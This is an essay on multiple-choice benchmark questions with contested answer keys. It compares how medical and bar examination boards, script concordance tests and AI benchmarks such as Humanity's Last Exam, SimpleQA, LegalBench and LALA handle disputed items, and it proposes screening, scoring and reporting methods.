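Not all textbooks include the rule about opinion. Frey and colleagues collected 40 rules from twenty textbooks and reference works, and none is about opinion. They left out any rule that appeared in only one book, so at most one of the twenty can have listed it separately. The closest rules on their list are that only one option should be correct and that the stem should be unambiguous.

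This lack of experiments is not very worrying. Frey and colleagues agree with an earlier textbook chapter that some rules make sense whatever experiments show. The rule about opinions seems to be one of them, since simple arithmetic is enough to show that people who know the material lose marks when the key is contested. An experiment would mainly measure how many marks they lose.

A bigger weakness is that the rule doesn't help a writer recognise an opinion. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, gives "Which country offers the best kebabs?" as a bad item. But one of the same article's sample true-false statements says that a museum is among the best tourist attractions in Istanbul, and in a sample matching exercise students have to pick the most beautiful of four Turkish cities. These samples are meant to illustrate formats, so their content may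 have received little attention. But if the rule's best-known advocate can overlook such items, a student copying quiz questions into a benchmark could too.

The 2002 list also allows the best-answer format, which permits questions of judgement, but it forbids questions of opinion. Question writers therefore need some way to distinguish the two.

### When "best" has one answer

Doctors and lawyers must pass best-answer examinations on matters of judgement in order to practise. If such questions were always unfair, medical and legal licensing would be seriously flawed.

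The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops American medical examinations, explained in NBME (2003) how a question can have one best answer even when more than one option is possible. In its example, examinees choose the most likely diagnosis from five diseases. The keyed answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, and the other four are possible to varying degrees. NBME places all five on a line from least to most correct. It says that experts would all agree on the most likely diagnosis, and that the question is sound as long as the options fit on a single continuum.

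For a diagnosis, that continuum is probability. If doctors followed a thousand patients with the same symptoms, they could count how many had each disease. Criticisms of Llewellyn's two styles of judging have no such scale. One criticism may apply more widely, another may be more serious where it applies, and a third may be harder to answer. Legal theory has no rule for how much each of these qualities should count.

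Advice for medical question writers can seem to contradict the evidence from MMLU. NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, tells writers in its *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2022) to include words such as "most" or "best" so that only one answer is correct. In MMLU's jurisprudence questions, the same kind of wording often came with a marked answer that could be disputed. Both can be true because these words single out one answer only if experts agree on how to rank the options.

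Arguments can also be ranked on a shared scale. *MBE Test Development* (Hill, 2015) includes sample questions from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), the multiple-choice part of the American bar examination. In one, a state forbids barbershops, but no other businesses, to display posters supporting political candidates. Two options say the law is unconstitutional, one because it singles out barbershops and the other because it restricts speech by its content without evidence of a compelling need. Both objections have some merit, but American courts usually let a state treat one trade differently from another if it has any rational reason, and they rarely accept restrictions on the content of political speech. Constitutional doctrine therefore ranks the second objection higher, which makes it the keyed answer, and even a lawyer who disagrees with this ranking knows what it is.

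The LSAT, the American law school admission test, can't rely on legal doctrine because its takers haven't studied law. Under its directions, they must choose the option that answers the question most accurately and completely, since more than one could conceivably answer it. In a typical item, they read a short argument and choose the option that, "if true", most weakens it. Suppose the argument is that speed cameras must have made a town safer, because accidents fell after it installed them. The options are that a bypass opened the same month and took half the traffic, that drivers dislike the cameras, that the cameras were expensive, and that a nearby town is considering them. Only the bypass offers another explanation for the fall in accidents.

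When an LSAT item includes the words "if true," test-takers must accept every option as true and judge only its effect on the argument. In MMLU's question about the fair play argument, the keyed objection was that the legal system is in fact unfair, and people can reject it because they think their own legal system is fair. Adding "if true" to the question would remove that dispute, but not the dispute over whether the argument ever applied to unfair systems.

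### What stands behind a board's key

A bar examiner can defend an answer key by pointing to a source outside the test. According to The Bar Examiner's *How Are Questions Written for NCBE's Exams* (2019), everyone who drafts a question for the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) must cite the rule, case or other authority that supports it. The exam also instructs candidates to apply generally accepted legal principles, an instruction that Jacksonville University's *MBE Resources* repeats for students.

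One of Hill's samples shows how much this instruction can matter. A builder agrees to put up a company's headquarters for $100 million. After a tornado closes a steel plant and the price of steel jumps, the company agrees to pay another million, but later refuses. The keyed answer is that the builder will probably win, because the change was fair in view of events that neither side expected. One distractor is that the builder gave nothing new for the extra money, which would defeat the claim under an older rule that some courts still follow. Without the instruction, a lawyer from a state with that rule would have good grounds to reject the keyed answer.

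Another sample question has a disagreement between states as its answer. A brother and sister own land jointly, so that whoever survives takes it all. The sister mortgages her share, and the brother dies. States differ on whether a mortgage transfers title to the lender, which would have ended the joint ownership, or only gives the lender a claim on the land. The correct choice says that the outcome depends on which theory the state follows. Someone writing philosophy questions could similarly ask which disagreement about Hume an answer depends on, rather than asking for the answer itself.

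The Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination, a multiple-choice ethics test for lawyers, covers established standards of professional conduct. The Bar Examiner stresses that the exam doesn't test personal ethical values. A candidate may think it wrong to keep a client's confession secret while an innocent person is in prison, and still know what the rules require.

Panels then check the draft. An MBE item takes up to three years to reach candidates. A staff lawyer checks the cited authority, confirms the key, and looks for distractors that could be a "second or partial" key. Two outside specialists, a practitioner and a professor, also consider whether more than one option might be correct. The drafting committee discusses their comments and revises or retires any item that still has problems. Medical examiners use a similar process on a larger scale, and NBME (2026) reports that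 its committees have more than 400 members.

These reviewers generally see the answer key, so their approval has the same weakness as a sighted audit. But unlike the people who audited MMLU, they are instructed to search for a second defensible answer and can use the cited authority to settle disagreements.

The next step is to try questions out on candidates. The Bar Examiner reports that 25 of the 200 questions on each MBE are unscored, and candidates can't tell which. A question may count later only if it is neither too easy nor too hard and candidates who get it right tend to score well overall. This second condition is the item-total correlation again, and it still can't detect a contested reading that the strongest candidates share. That matters less on a bar examination, because the MBE is meant in large part to measure knowledge of what the profession generally accepts, whereas people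 don't take a jurisprudence score to mean knowledge of one textbook's opinion of Llewellyn.

Boards keep checking questions after the examination. Before final MBE scores are calculated, staff look at how each item performed and send doubtful ones back to committee members, who confirm the key and consider whether the wording misled candidates. According to Hill, items get a second look because they were extremely difficult or because candidates complained about them. The LSAT also has a procedure for challenging questions, and published past papers mark a few items as removed from scoring.

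Diplomate Digest (2019), a newsletter for certified eye doctors, describes a rescored item that only 54% of a generally strong group had answered correctly. Some had complained that the case was too long to read in 60 seconds, and others that it should have mentioned earlier eye surgery. A specialist agreed, and the board gave a mark to everyone who took the item and replaced it. On the hypothetical 108-item test, crediting all 15 contested items would give Ames, Boyd and Cole 100% each. It would also raise the score of a model that knows half of the sound material from 50% to 56.9%, so dropping the items is better when scores need to distinguish ignorance from disagreement.

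It is harder to tell how often the boards' safeguards fail, because boards describe their procedures in detail but keep most live questions secret. Outsiders can't read a whole recent examination as they can read MMLU. The procedures also work only if people follow them. In February 2025 California used its own multiple-choice questions instead of the MBE's. Basick and Moran (2025), in *California bar exam plunges to new low amid scandal*, criticise the use of AI-generated questions and conflicts of interest in checking them. The State Bar acknowledged that the firm it employed to validate the examination had used AI to develop 23 of the 171 scored questions.

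California's syllabus also caused problems. Daily Journal's *Bar exam blunders and the crisis the State Bar continues to ignore* lists 57 rules, including the crime of mayhem, that appeared on the state's new content map but in none of the 1,991 released MBE questions that the commentators checked. A question on mayhem may have a sound key, but an anchor protects candidates only if they know about it, and these candidates had prepared for a different body of law.

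### Script concordance tests

Doctors disagree about some cases, and a few medical educators have tried to score the disagreement instead of removing it. In a script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues developed in Montreal, the candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then rates how a new finding changes the diagnosis, from much less likely to much more likely. The scoring key comes from a panel, usually of 10 to 20 experienced doctors, who answer the same questions. The panel's most popular answer earns a full mark, and the other answers earn credit in proportion to the number of members who chose them.

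The next table works this out for two invented items with a panel of 15.

| The diagnosis becomes | Panel votes, item 1 | Credit | Panel votes, item 2 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much less likely | 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Less likely | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Neither more nor less likely | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.13 |
| More likely | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Much more likely | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scoring seems reasonable for the first item, because the panel agrees on the direction and differs over the strength. It is stranger for the second, where two candidates who draw opposite conclusions earn 1 and 0.75, while one who thinks the finding makes no difference earns almost nothing.

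Matthew Lineberry, Clarence Kreiter and Georges Bordage made this criticism in *Medical Education* in 2013. If a finding really makes a disease more likely, the six doctors who voted the other way were wrong, yet candidates who make the same mistake earn credit for it. They also showed that candidates could raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale, where panels seldom put most of their votes. In one large set of results, a candidate who chose the midpoint every time would have outscored most candidates who used the scale as intended.

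The method would raise the score of Cole, who rejects the author's reading of all 15 contested items. If experts split 12 to 8 in the author's favour on each item, Cole would earn two-thirds of a mark for each and score 95.4% instead of 86.1%. But an item with partial credit measures little when opinion is evenly spread. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, support for the three main theories of ethics was so even that virtue ethics would earn 1 mark, deontology 0.87 and consequentialism 0.83. Someone who knew nothing about ethics would average 0.90 by picking one of the three at random.

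### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's organisers wrote rules against contested answers from the start. *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, CAIS's call for questions, required answers that other experts in the field would accept and that were free from "personal taste, ambiguity, or subjectivity". Contributors also had to include any necessary context and definitions in the question.

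*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for its reviewers, who held graduate degrees. Any question about what is moral or immoral scored zero and was rejected. Legal questions needed a date, such as "as of 2024". In philosophy and psychology, reviewers usually checked that the contributor's explanation referred to a book, a paper or a standard theory.

The ban on moral questions is clear and easy to enforce, and it excludes items that ask outright for a moral view. The check on philosophy questions is weaker. A reference shows only that somebody holds the view, so the answer can still be contested unless the question states who holds it.

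One of HLE's published sample questions asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104. It ties the answer to recent research by four named scholars on one tradition of pronouncing Biblical Hebrew. That research would fail to settle the answer only if the four disagreed about a syllable in that verse.

Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and could pass an answer they couldn't assess if it seemed plausible. Each question got one to three reviews in the first round, and organisers or selected reviewers approved the final set in the second.

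Bar examiners review a trial question if almost nobody gets it right, but Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) required questions that models got wrong. It accepted a short-answer question only if every model that tried it failed, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one succeeded. The prizes, $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, went to contributors whose answer keys differed from the models' answers.

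Phan and colleagues measured how often experts disagreed with the questions in their benchmark. Experts from American research universities checked a sample of 200 questions, and the question writers could reply to their objections. The organisers then removed or revised similar questions elsewhere in the set and repeated the check on another 200. They estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%, or about 385 of the 2,500 public questions. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%, which would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

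Phan and colleagues attribute some of that gap to reviewers who didn't know a crucial fact, such as a result in a decades-old paper. A reply from the question's author helps in such cases. It helps less with an interpretive item, because the author may persuade a reviewer that the keyed answer is defensible without persuading her that it is the best one. Phan and colleagues also told reviewers that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the "most plausible" option. That may suit a chemistry question, which later experiments could settle, but in philosophy it brings back the problem of the missing scale. They give no separate figure for philosophy or law. A later audit accepted only about a quarter of all HLE questions as published.

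### SimpleQA and its verified version

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in 2024. Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. Writers also had to specify what kind of answer they wanted. For example, they would ask "In which city did they meet?" rather than "Where did they meet?", which could mean a city or a building.

OpenAI enforced the rule with a blind key check, in which a second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer. It kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions and disagreed with the key on 56. The researchers attributed half of these disagreements to mistakes by the third person or the automatic grader, and the other half to real faults such as ambiguous wording or conflicting websites. OpenAI therefore estimated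 the error rate at about 3%.

Two people will often fail to catch an evenly contested item. If each chooses between two readings at random, they agree half the time, and the item stays in. A third person then disagrees with only half of the contested items that remain. So if most of the remaining faults were of this kind, the true rate would be nearer 6% than 3%.

SimpleQA probably has few questions with contested answers because it usually asks for a name, a date or a number, in subjects such as science, politics, art, sport and video games. Its answers could still be wrong, since Wikipedia was among the sources for roughly four in five questions, and two people who look up the same page will agree on its mistakes.

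*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a 1,000-question revision of SimpleQA by Lukas Haas, Gal Yona and colleagues at Google. They found wrong and noisy labels, near-duplicate questions and an uneven spread of topics in the original. They removed duplicates, rebalanced the topics, and compared sources to deal with questions on which websites conflicted. For some numerical questions, they also set a range of acceptable answers, which suits quantities such as river lengths, where measurements differ.

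A corrected set from a second company is good evidence that the first check missed problems. It isn't a clean measure of how many, because the new version also has a different mix of questions, which can change a model's score by itself. Accepting a range of answers makes sense for estimates of a river's length, which lie close together on a scale, but it has no obvious counterpart in philosophy because there is no such scale for comparing two readings of Kant.

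### LegalBench

Law may be the field where benchmark builders can most easily borrow from examination boards. LegalBench, which Neel Guha, Julian Nyarko, Daniel Ho, Christopher Ré and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 162 tasks from 40 contributors, many of them lawyers or legal scholars. Its builders mostly avoided contested answers by including only questions with objectively correct answers, and they acknowledge that this makes the benchmark unsuited to testing legal reasoning on which reasonable people may differ.

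One task is about hearsay, roughly a statement made outside court that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. If the issue is whether Rebecca was ill, her telling Ronald that she felt unwell is hearsay. If the issue is whether David is fast, his setting a school running record is not hearsay, because setting a record isn't a statement. Lawyers who want to abolish the hearsay rule will classify both examples the same way as lawyers who support it.

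Other tasks come closer to having contested answers. In one, the model must place a trademark in one of five categories according to how distinctive the name is for the product. The categories are standard American law, but courts have long found it hard to separate names that describe a product from names that merely suggest something about it. People can therefore agree on the rule and still dispute how it applies, as the justices did when they had to decide whether trading a gun for drugs was "using" it.

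The people who designed each task were also the main enforcers of the rule, so its success depends on how well they chose clear examples. LegalBench has no equivalent of the MBE's trial use on thousands of law graduates, and no direct counterpart across its 162 tasks to HLE's repeated samples of 200. A model that scores well has shown that it can apply many legal rules to fairly clear facts. LegalBench's builders chose not to score the separate skill of weighing two good arguments in a hard case.

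## A screening procedure, and what to do with the questions it removes

LegalBench relied on clear examples. A benchmark builder who can't do the same needs a procedure that others can repeat. The procedure below uses methods from examination boards, audits and surveys, and starts with the steps that take the least effort.

1. Flag every stem that ranks arguments or asks for a verdict.
2. For every item, flagged or not, look for a source that supports the key, such as a passage in the thinker's work, a statute, a judgment or a survey.
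3. Name that source in the stem. If there isn't one, drop the item.
4. Have experts from different schools of thought answer the item without seeing the key.
5. Ask each expert to write the best defence they can of every option they rejected.
6. Once models have taken the test, check the response statistics and send suspicious items back to the experts.
7. Record the reason for every removal.

Nobody appears to have run the whole sequence on a benchmark, so its order and combined effect are untested. The individual steps have more evidence to support them, though some have more than others.

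### The evidence for each step

MMLU's jurisprudence subset gives a rough idea of what flagging catches. About 35 of its 108 stems use words such as "best", "most", "least", "strongest" or "main" to rank the options. These include 10 of the 15 questions with contestable keys, so 29% of the flagged questions were contestable, compared with 7% of the rest. But flagging missed both versions of the question about the revival of natural law, and it caught 25 questions with settled keys. Flagging is useful for choosing which questions to read most closely, but it doesn't justify deleting a question.

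Checking answer keys against sources is slow but feasible. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a 1,365-item test of knowledge about MRI scanners, went through nine rounds of AI-assisted screening, followed by a review of items against primary sources. Its builders held back a question about eye safety until they could confirm the answer against current medical guidance. In philosophy, finding a passage that supports the answer isn't enough, and the question usually has to ask what the source says.

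Some builders already anchor their questions in this way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 factual questions that an automated system wrote and revised. The system changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about a copper mine's output as too ambiguous.

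Rewriting a question can introduce new errors. Balepur and colleagues had three language models rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, using a list of the writing rules each question broke. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced a new error into more than half of the questions. A rewritten question should therefore go through the screening again from the first step.

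Blind answering has the best support, because in *HEART-Bench* it revealed disagreement over items that had all passed a check with the answer key visible. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data analysis, three reviewers gave the same verdict at 26 of 30 checkpoints. But the paper warns that such figures measure the reviewers' consistency, and that other evidence is needed to show they applied the right rule. This is a reason to check sources as well as votes.

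Asking experts to defend the distractors is a proposal that has not been tested directly. It is meant for items like the one on Bentham's calculus, where experts may choose the keyed answer mainly because the other options are badly worded. If experts only voted, that item would pass, but a written defence of the option about social background would show that a better-worded version of it could compete with the keyed answer. A clever philosopher can defend almost anything, so one safeguard is to count a defence only if it cites a text, theory or fact, and if a second expert agrees that a competent colleague could choose the option for that reason.

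There is some evidence that response statistics help reviewers find bad items. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions. Experts then re-examined 40 of them, 20 that every model had answered correctly and 20 that almost none had. They removed two and sent 19 back for revision, but without a random sample for comparison it's impossible to tell how much the selection helped. Statistics can also catch problems that experts miss. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found MMLU-Pro items that separated strong models from weak ones poorly, even though experts had reviewed that test. But if models interpret a question the same way, their responses won't show that its answer is contested.

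*Automated item evaluation* (2026) describes an examination programme that, among other grounds, rejects an item without further review if a distractor has a higher item-total correlation than the key. The same check would be useful in a benchmark, where it would flag questions on which the strong models tend to choose a distractor over the key.

The same list has a category for items rejected with no comment or for unclear reasons, and readers can't learn much from those. *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test about tutoring videos, gives more useful detail. Three experts audited 360 of its items, and the paper explains why each of four was removed: two lacked visual evidence, one had an ambiguous answer and one tested the wrong skill. A philosophy benchmark could add "experts defend two answers" as a reason, and publish the votes and arguments. Later researchers could then count contested answer keys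 separately from wrong ones, which is hard to do with the published audits of MMLU and HLE.

### The Llewellyn question, rewritten

One MMLU question asks for the "most compelling" criticism of Llewellyn's distinction between the Grand and Formal Styles. The keyed answer is that it is misleading to pigeon-hole judges, and the main rival is that the styles don't differ. The first step flags the stem. At the second step, a test builder could probably find a critic who makes the keyed objection, but no source could establish that it is the most compelling one.

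The smallest repair would be to begin the stem with "According to Wacks's *Understanding Jurisprudence*", if the book does rank the criticisms. The item would then have a checkable key, but it would test whether a model remembers one textbook's opinion. Llewellyn's own book makes a better anchor:

> In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), how does Karl Llewellyn say that courts working in the Formal Style present their decisions?
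> (A) As deductions from existing rules
> (B) As choices between competing policies
> (C) As predictions of what later courts will do
> (D) As compromises between the parties

The key is A. Option B is closer to the Grand Style, C is based on an idea that other realists applied to law in general, and D is unrelated to the distinction. The stem is only about how Llewellyn describes these courts, so an admirer of his and a sceptic who thinks all judges reason alike would both choose A.

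The anchored version tests much less than the original. To answer the original well, a student would need to understand the distinction, know what critics have said about it, and weigh their objections. The anchored version requires only the first of these, and a student who has memorised a one-paragraph summary could get it right, as could a model that can't think of a single objection to Llewellyn. Results from a benchmark made of such items should therefore be reported as knowledge of what legal theorists wrote, not as skill in legal theory.

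### What three reviewers can catch

How well blind answering works depends heavily on who answers. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 150 of them contested, and the builder keeps an item only if three experts' answers all match the key. Suppose also that each expert matches the key 95% of the time on sound items, allowing for slips, and half the time on contested ones.

If the experts answer independently, a contested item has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of being kept, and a sound one has an 85.7% chance (0.95³). About 19 contested items and 729 sound ones remain. The screening reduces the contested share from 15% to 2.5%, but it also removes about 14% of the sound items.

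Now suppose that all three experts belong to the author's school and match contested keys 90% of the time. A contested item then passes the screen with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so 109 of the 150 remain. The contested share falls only to 13.0%, and the builder loses as many sound items as before.

| Panel and rule | Contested items kept | Sound items kept | Contested share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
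| Three undecided experts, all must match | 12.5% | 85.7% | 2.5% |
| Three undecided experts, two must match | 50.0% | 99.3% | 8.2% |
| Three from the author's school, all must match | 72.9% | 85.7% | 13.0% |
| One from the author's school, one from a rival school, one undecided, all must match | 4.5% | 85.7% | 0.9% |
| Eight undecided experts, seven must match | 3.5% | 94.3% | 0.7% |

The fourth row assumes that the expert from the rival school matches contested keys 10% of the time. The panel in that row does better than three undecided experts for the same amount of work, which is the argument for choosing reviewers by school. Choosing them at random is risky because, if half the field belongs to the author's school, a panel of three will come entirely from that school one time in eight.

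A bigger panel with a less strict rule also works well, because a question can still pass if one expert makes a mistake. Eight experts per question is expensive, but *ChemExplain* (2026) used eight for each of its 600 chemistry questions. At least five of the eight chose the keyed answer on 94.0% of the questions. However, an evenly contested question would pass this five-of-eight rule 36% of the time. If all 36 questions that failed were evenly contested, about 20 others like them would have passed.

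The 14% loss matters because experts probably make mistakes most often on the hardest items, so a strict rule would make the test easier as well as removing contested items. A test builder can recover some of the lost items by asking a lone dissenter to check the source. An expert who misread the question will usually say so, but if the expert still prefers another answer after reading the source, the builder has good reason to drop the item.

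### Names and dates

Screening could reduce a benchmark to names and dates by removing the questions that test the skills the humanities teach. For example, law teachers often ask students whether a court decided a case rightly, and they care more about the reasoning than the answer. A procedure that removes every request for a verdict would exclude this exercise.

AA-Omniscience shows how the search for uncontested answers can lead to questions that don't test understanding. Jackson and colleagues require a short, exact answer, "such as dates, names, numbers, locations". One of the benchmark's philosophy questions, printed in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), is about the year in which Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". A model could give the correct year without being able to explain the phrase.

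The danger raised in the objection is real, but the removed items test less than the objection implies. A model answers the original Llewellyn question with one letter, which doesn't show whether it weighed the criticisms or matched a phrase from a quiz. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote, in explaining the purpose of MMLU's humanities questions, that legal understanding includes giving answers with stipulations and explanations, but a model choosing from A to D can give neither. Balepur and colleagues draw on education research to make the broader point that multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, understanding and application, and that it is hard to write ones that test analysis and evaluation.

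Hard to write doesn't mean impossible, and an item with a settled key can demand some reasoning. For example:

> A historian claims that American courts of the 1880s worked mainly in what Llewellyn called the Formal Style. Which finding, if true, would count against the claim?
> (A) Their opinions often openly weighed a rule's effects on trade.
> (B) Their opinions often cited earlier cases.
> (C) Most of the judges had practised as lawyers.
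> (D) Many litigants complained of delay.

The answer is A, whatever the test-taker thinks of Llewellyn. To answer correctly, a model has to understand the distinction well enough to recognise evidence against a claim that uses it. Questions about what an argument assumes, which premise a critic must reject, or how a stated rule applies to new facts work the same way. Screening also needn't remove every ranking question, since many have settled answers.

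Such items still can't show whether a model can build an argument or decide between two good ones. A benchmark that claims to cover philosophy or legal theory as a discipline needs another way to test that.

### Four other ways to score a contested question

The removed questions are useful for this because experts have already shown that their answers are open to dispute. The next table gives the marks that four test-takers would earn on one question with four options, two of them defensible. Three of the test-takers are the equally knowledgeable experts from the earlier examples, and the fourth is a guesser. Ames is undecided, Boyd shares the author's reading, and Cole rejects it. The marks for Ames and the guesser are averages.

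| Scoring method | Ames | Boyd | Cole | Blind guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both defensible answers accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Credit in proportion to a panel's votes, split 9 to 6 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Written case for each reading, marked well | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest repair is to accept both answers. Cole then no longer loses a mark for following a school of thought that the answer key rejects. This repair also suits the materials question in HLE, where two values for a number of loading cycles were equally standard. But half the options now earn a mark, so the question measures knowledge less well than a sound one does. It also gives no extra credit to a model that understands why experts disagree.

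Scoring against the spread of expert opinion keeps more information, and script concordance tests have long done this in medicine. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries this in jurisprudence. Three annotators with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and placed each one on fourteen scales, such as natural law against legal positivism. They could also answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". The researchers kept all 9,240 labels and scored each model by its average rate of agreement with the three annotators.

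Pairs of annotators agreed 69% of the time, with a moderate kappa of 0.474. Leading models agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. No model can reach 100% under this scoring, because when the annotators split two to one, a model can match at most two of them. The 69% figure implies a ceiling between 79% and 85%, which is what a model would score if it always gave the most popular label. Readers need that ceiling to interpret a score. Three people are also too few to show how opinion in a field is distributed. A high score shows only that a model predicts what annotators will say.

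Zheng and colleagues also set a task that turns contested legal questions into anchored ones. The model receives a justice's profile on the fourteen scales, without the name, and must predict how that justice answered the main question in a case. The justice's vote is on record, so the answer key is reliable even when the legal question is contested. Without a profile, ten models took the majority's side 91% of the time on average. With a profile, they correctly predicted 83% of the majority opinions and 41% of the dissents. The profiles affected the models' answers, but the models still leaned towards the majority.

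Asking for the best case for each reading tests more of what a philosopher does. The Llewellyn question could become "Give the strongest argument for saying that the distinction pigeon-holes judges, and the strongest for saying that the two styles don't really differ." A marker of either school can give full marks without conceding anything. A further proposal is to include some questions where only one reading is defensible and to take marks off answers that invent a dispute, because a model could otherwise learn to produce two sides for every question.

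Balepur and colleagues suggest a format that stays closer to multiple choice. The model picks an option and explains its choice, and a strong explanation of a "wrong" answer earns partial credit. Cole would get some credit for a well-argued A. A marker then has to judge the explanation, which raises the same difficulties as marking any written answer.

### Written answers and the LALA benchmark

The best recent example of a test with written answers is the Literature and Linguistics Analysis Benchmark, or LALA, described in *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026). It has 236 open questions written by seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars, who also supplied an ideal answer to each question they wrote. Six of these contributors marked the answers of 17 models, giving 0 for little or no successful analysis, 1 for a substantial but incomplete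 or partly wrong analysis, and 2 for a satisfactory one.

Some questions test whether a model recognizes an ambiguity. In one, a speaker says that there is a lot of backstory to explain, and the listener replies, "Drop the lore man." That could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and full credit requires both readings. DeepSeek R1 stated with certainty that the listener didn't want the story, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was equally definite that the listener did and dismissed the other meaning. The 17 models averaged 12% of the maximum mark. A multiple-choice version with only one keyed answer would have marked one of these two mistaken answers correct.

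On 222 of the questions, Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3% of the available marks, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%. On average, the models did better on logic (45.3%) than on literary analysis (35.1%). The scores were spread out enough to tell models apart, at a time when the leading models had similarly high scores on MMLU-Pro.

The marks are less reliable. Only one person marked each answer, so nobody can calculate how often two experts would have agreed. The markers could see which model had written each answer. About 50 of the ideal answers were just examples of a good response, so the markers had to judge other responses for themselves.

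Foster and colleagues checked the results with a second run, in which models answered reworded versions of the 222 questions and GPT-5.6 Sol marked the responses using the same ideal answers. Its ranking of the models was almost identical to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Foster and colleagues take this as evidence that marks do not depend on the assessor's preferences.

It is only a partial answer, because the models' scores ranged from 2.5% to 72.3%, and even rough marking will put models that far apart in the right order. Marks on individual questions were much less stable. About a fifth of the time, a model's human mark on a question differed by a point or more from Sol's average mark for the reworded versions. On one question the human marks averaged 88% and Sol's 2%. Some of the difference arises because the two runs had no answers in common.

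More importantly, both runs relied on the same ideal answers. An ideal answer written by one person can be contested, just as a multiple-choice key can, and agreement between the runs can't reveal this. For example, one question quotes Othello's speech about Desdemona, "when I love thee not Chaos is come again", and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions. According to the ideal answer, it doesn't, because he has no suspicions yet and his endearment is total and unambiguous. Most critics would accept that the question has a false premise. But Iago has already dropped his first hint earlier in the scene, and a critic who hears foreboding in the line could reject "unambiguous".

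Using models as markers is cheaper but adds errors. Sol and a smaller model, Qwen3 14B, marked the same responses and gave the same mark 66.5% of the time. One disagreement involved a question in which Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, has just given Jane a gardener's telephone number. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he found it in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. One model's explanation invented a vinyl record and a song about a gardener. Qwen gave that explanation full marks, and Sol gave it zero.

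*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) cites research in which models marked worse when given a detailed solution, because they followed its wording instead of checking the physics. In literature or philosophy, the same tendency would favour answers that repeat the question writer's interpretation.

Several fixes are simple. Foster and colleagues recommend hiding the models' names, adding independent human marks, and listing in the ideal answer every reading a complete response must mention. Choosing two markers from different schools would also help, for the same reason as in blind answering.

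Human marking makes written answers too expensive for large question sets. LALA needed 4,012 human marks for 17 models. Marking that many models' answers to MMLU's 14,079 test questions just once would take about 239,000 marks, while marking their answers to the 15 contestable jurisprudence questions twice would take only 510. It therefore makes sense to use multiple choice for settled knowledge and written answers for disputed questions. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) divided its tasks in much this way for life cycle assessment, the study of products' environmental effects. It used multiple choice for factual tasks and had experts rate answers to the open-ended ones on a scale, because many of those had no standard answer.

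### Reporting a benchmark that nobody can rebuild

Developers will keep quoting scores from old tests. They can't change the questions, because a new version would break comparisons with earlier models, but they can report the scores more informatively. Suppose two models each match the key on 98 of MMLU's 108 jurisprudence questions.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled questions (90) | 88 | 84 |
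| Contestable questions (15) | 9 | 14 |
| Wrong key or no correct answer (3) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 98 (90.7%) | 98 (90.7%) |
| Score on settled questions | 97.8% | 93.3% |

The two models tie on the total, which is the only score usually reported. The separate scores suggest that Model 1 has more knowledge of jurisprudence and that Model 2's answers match the textbook more often, although a gap of four questions could easily be luck. A good report would label the original total "agreement with the published key", keep it for comparison with older models, and give the score on settled questions beside it.

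The list of contestable questions should come from people who haven't seen the scores. Otherwise, a developer could drop the questions its own model missed. Because the list depends on judgement, the report should also test a stricter and a more lenient version, and state whether the ranking changes between them. For jurisprudence, these versions would remove 11 and 19 contestable questions. *BioEVAL* discloses its exclusions and reports scores on 359 of its 380 questions. However, its auditors chose half of the questions they re-examined because models had done badly on them, so the exclusions may have raised the scores.

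Publishing each model's chosen option for every question would let others apply their own list of contested questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends recording the model's settings and storing the original question separately from the exact prompt the model received. Separate storage matters for contested questions because a prompt line such as "answer according to American law" can settle a question that the original wording leaves open.

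For some old results, only the total score is available. If that score is *S* and a share *c* of the test is contested, the model's accuracy on the sound questions must lie between (*S* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) and *S*/(1 − *c*), or 100% if that is lower. The lower limit assumes that the model matched every contested key, and the upper limit assumes that it matched none. A score of 91% on the jurisprudence subset, where 15 of 108 keys are contested, gives a range of about 90% to 100%, ignoring the three faulty keys.
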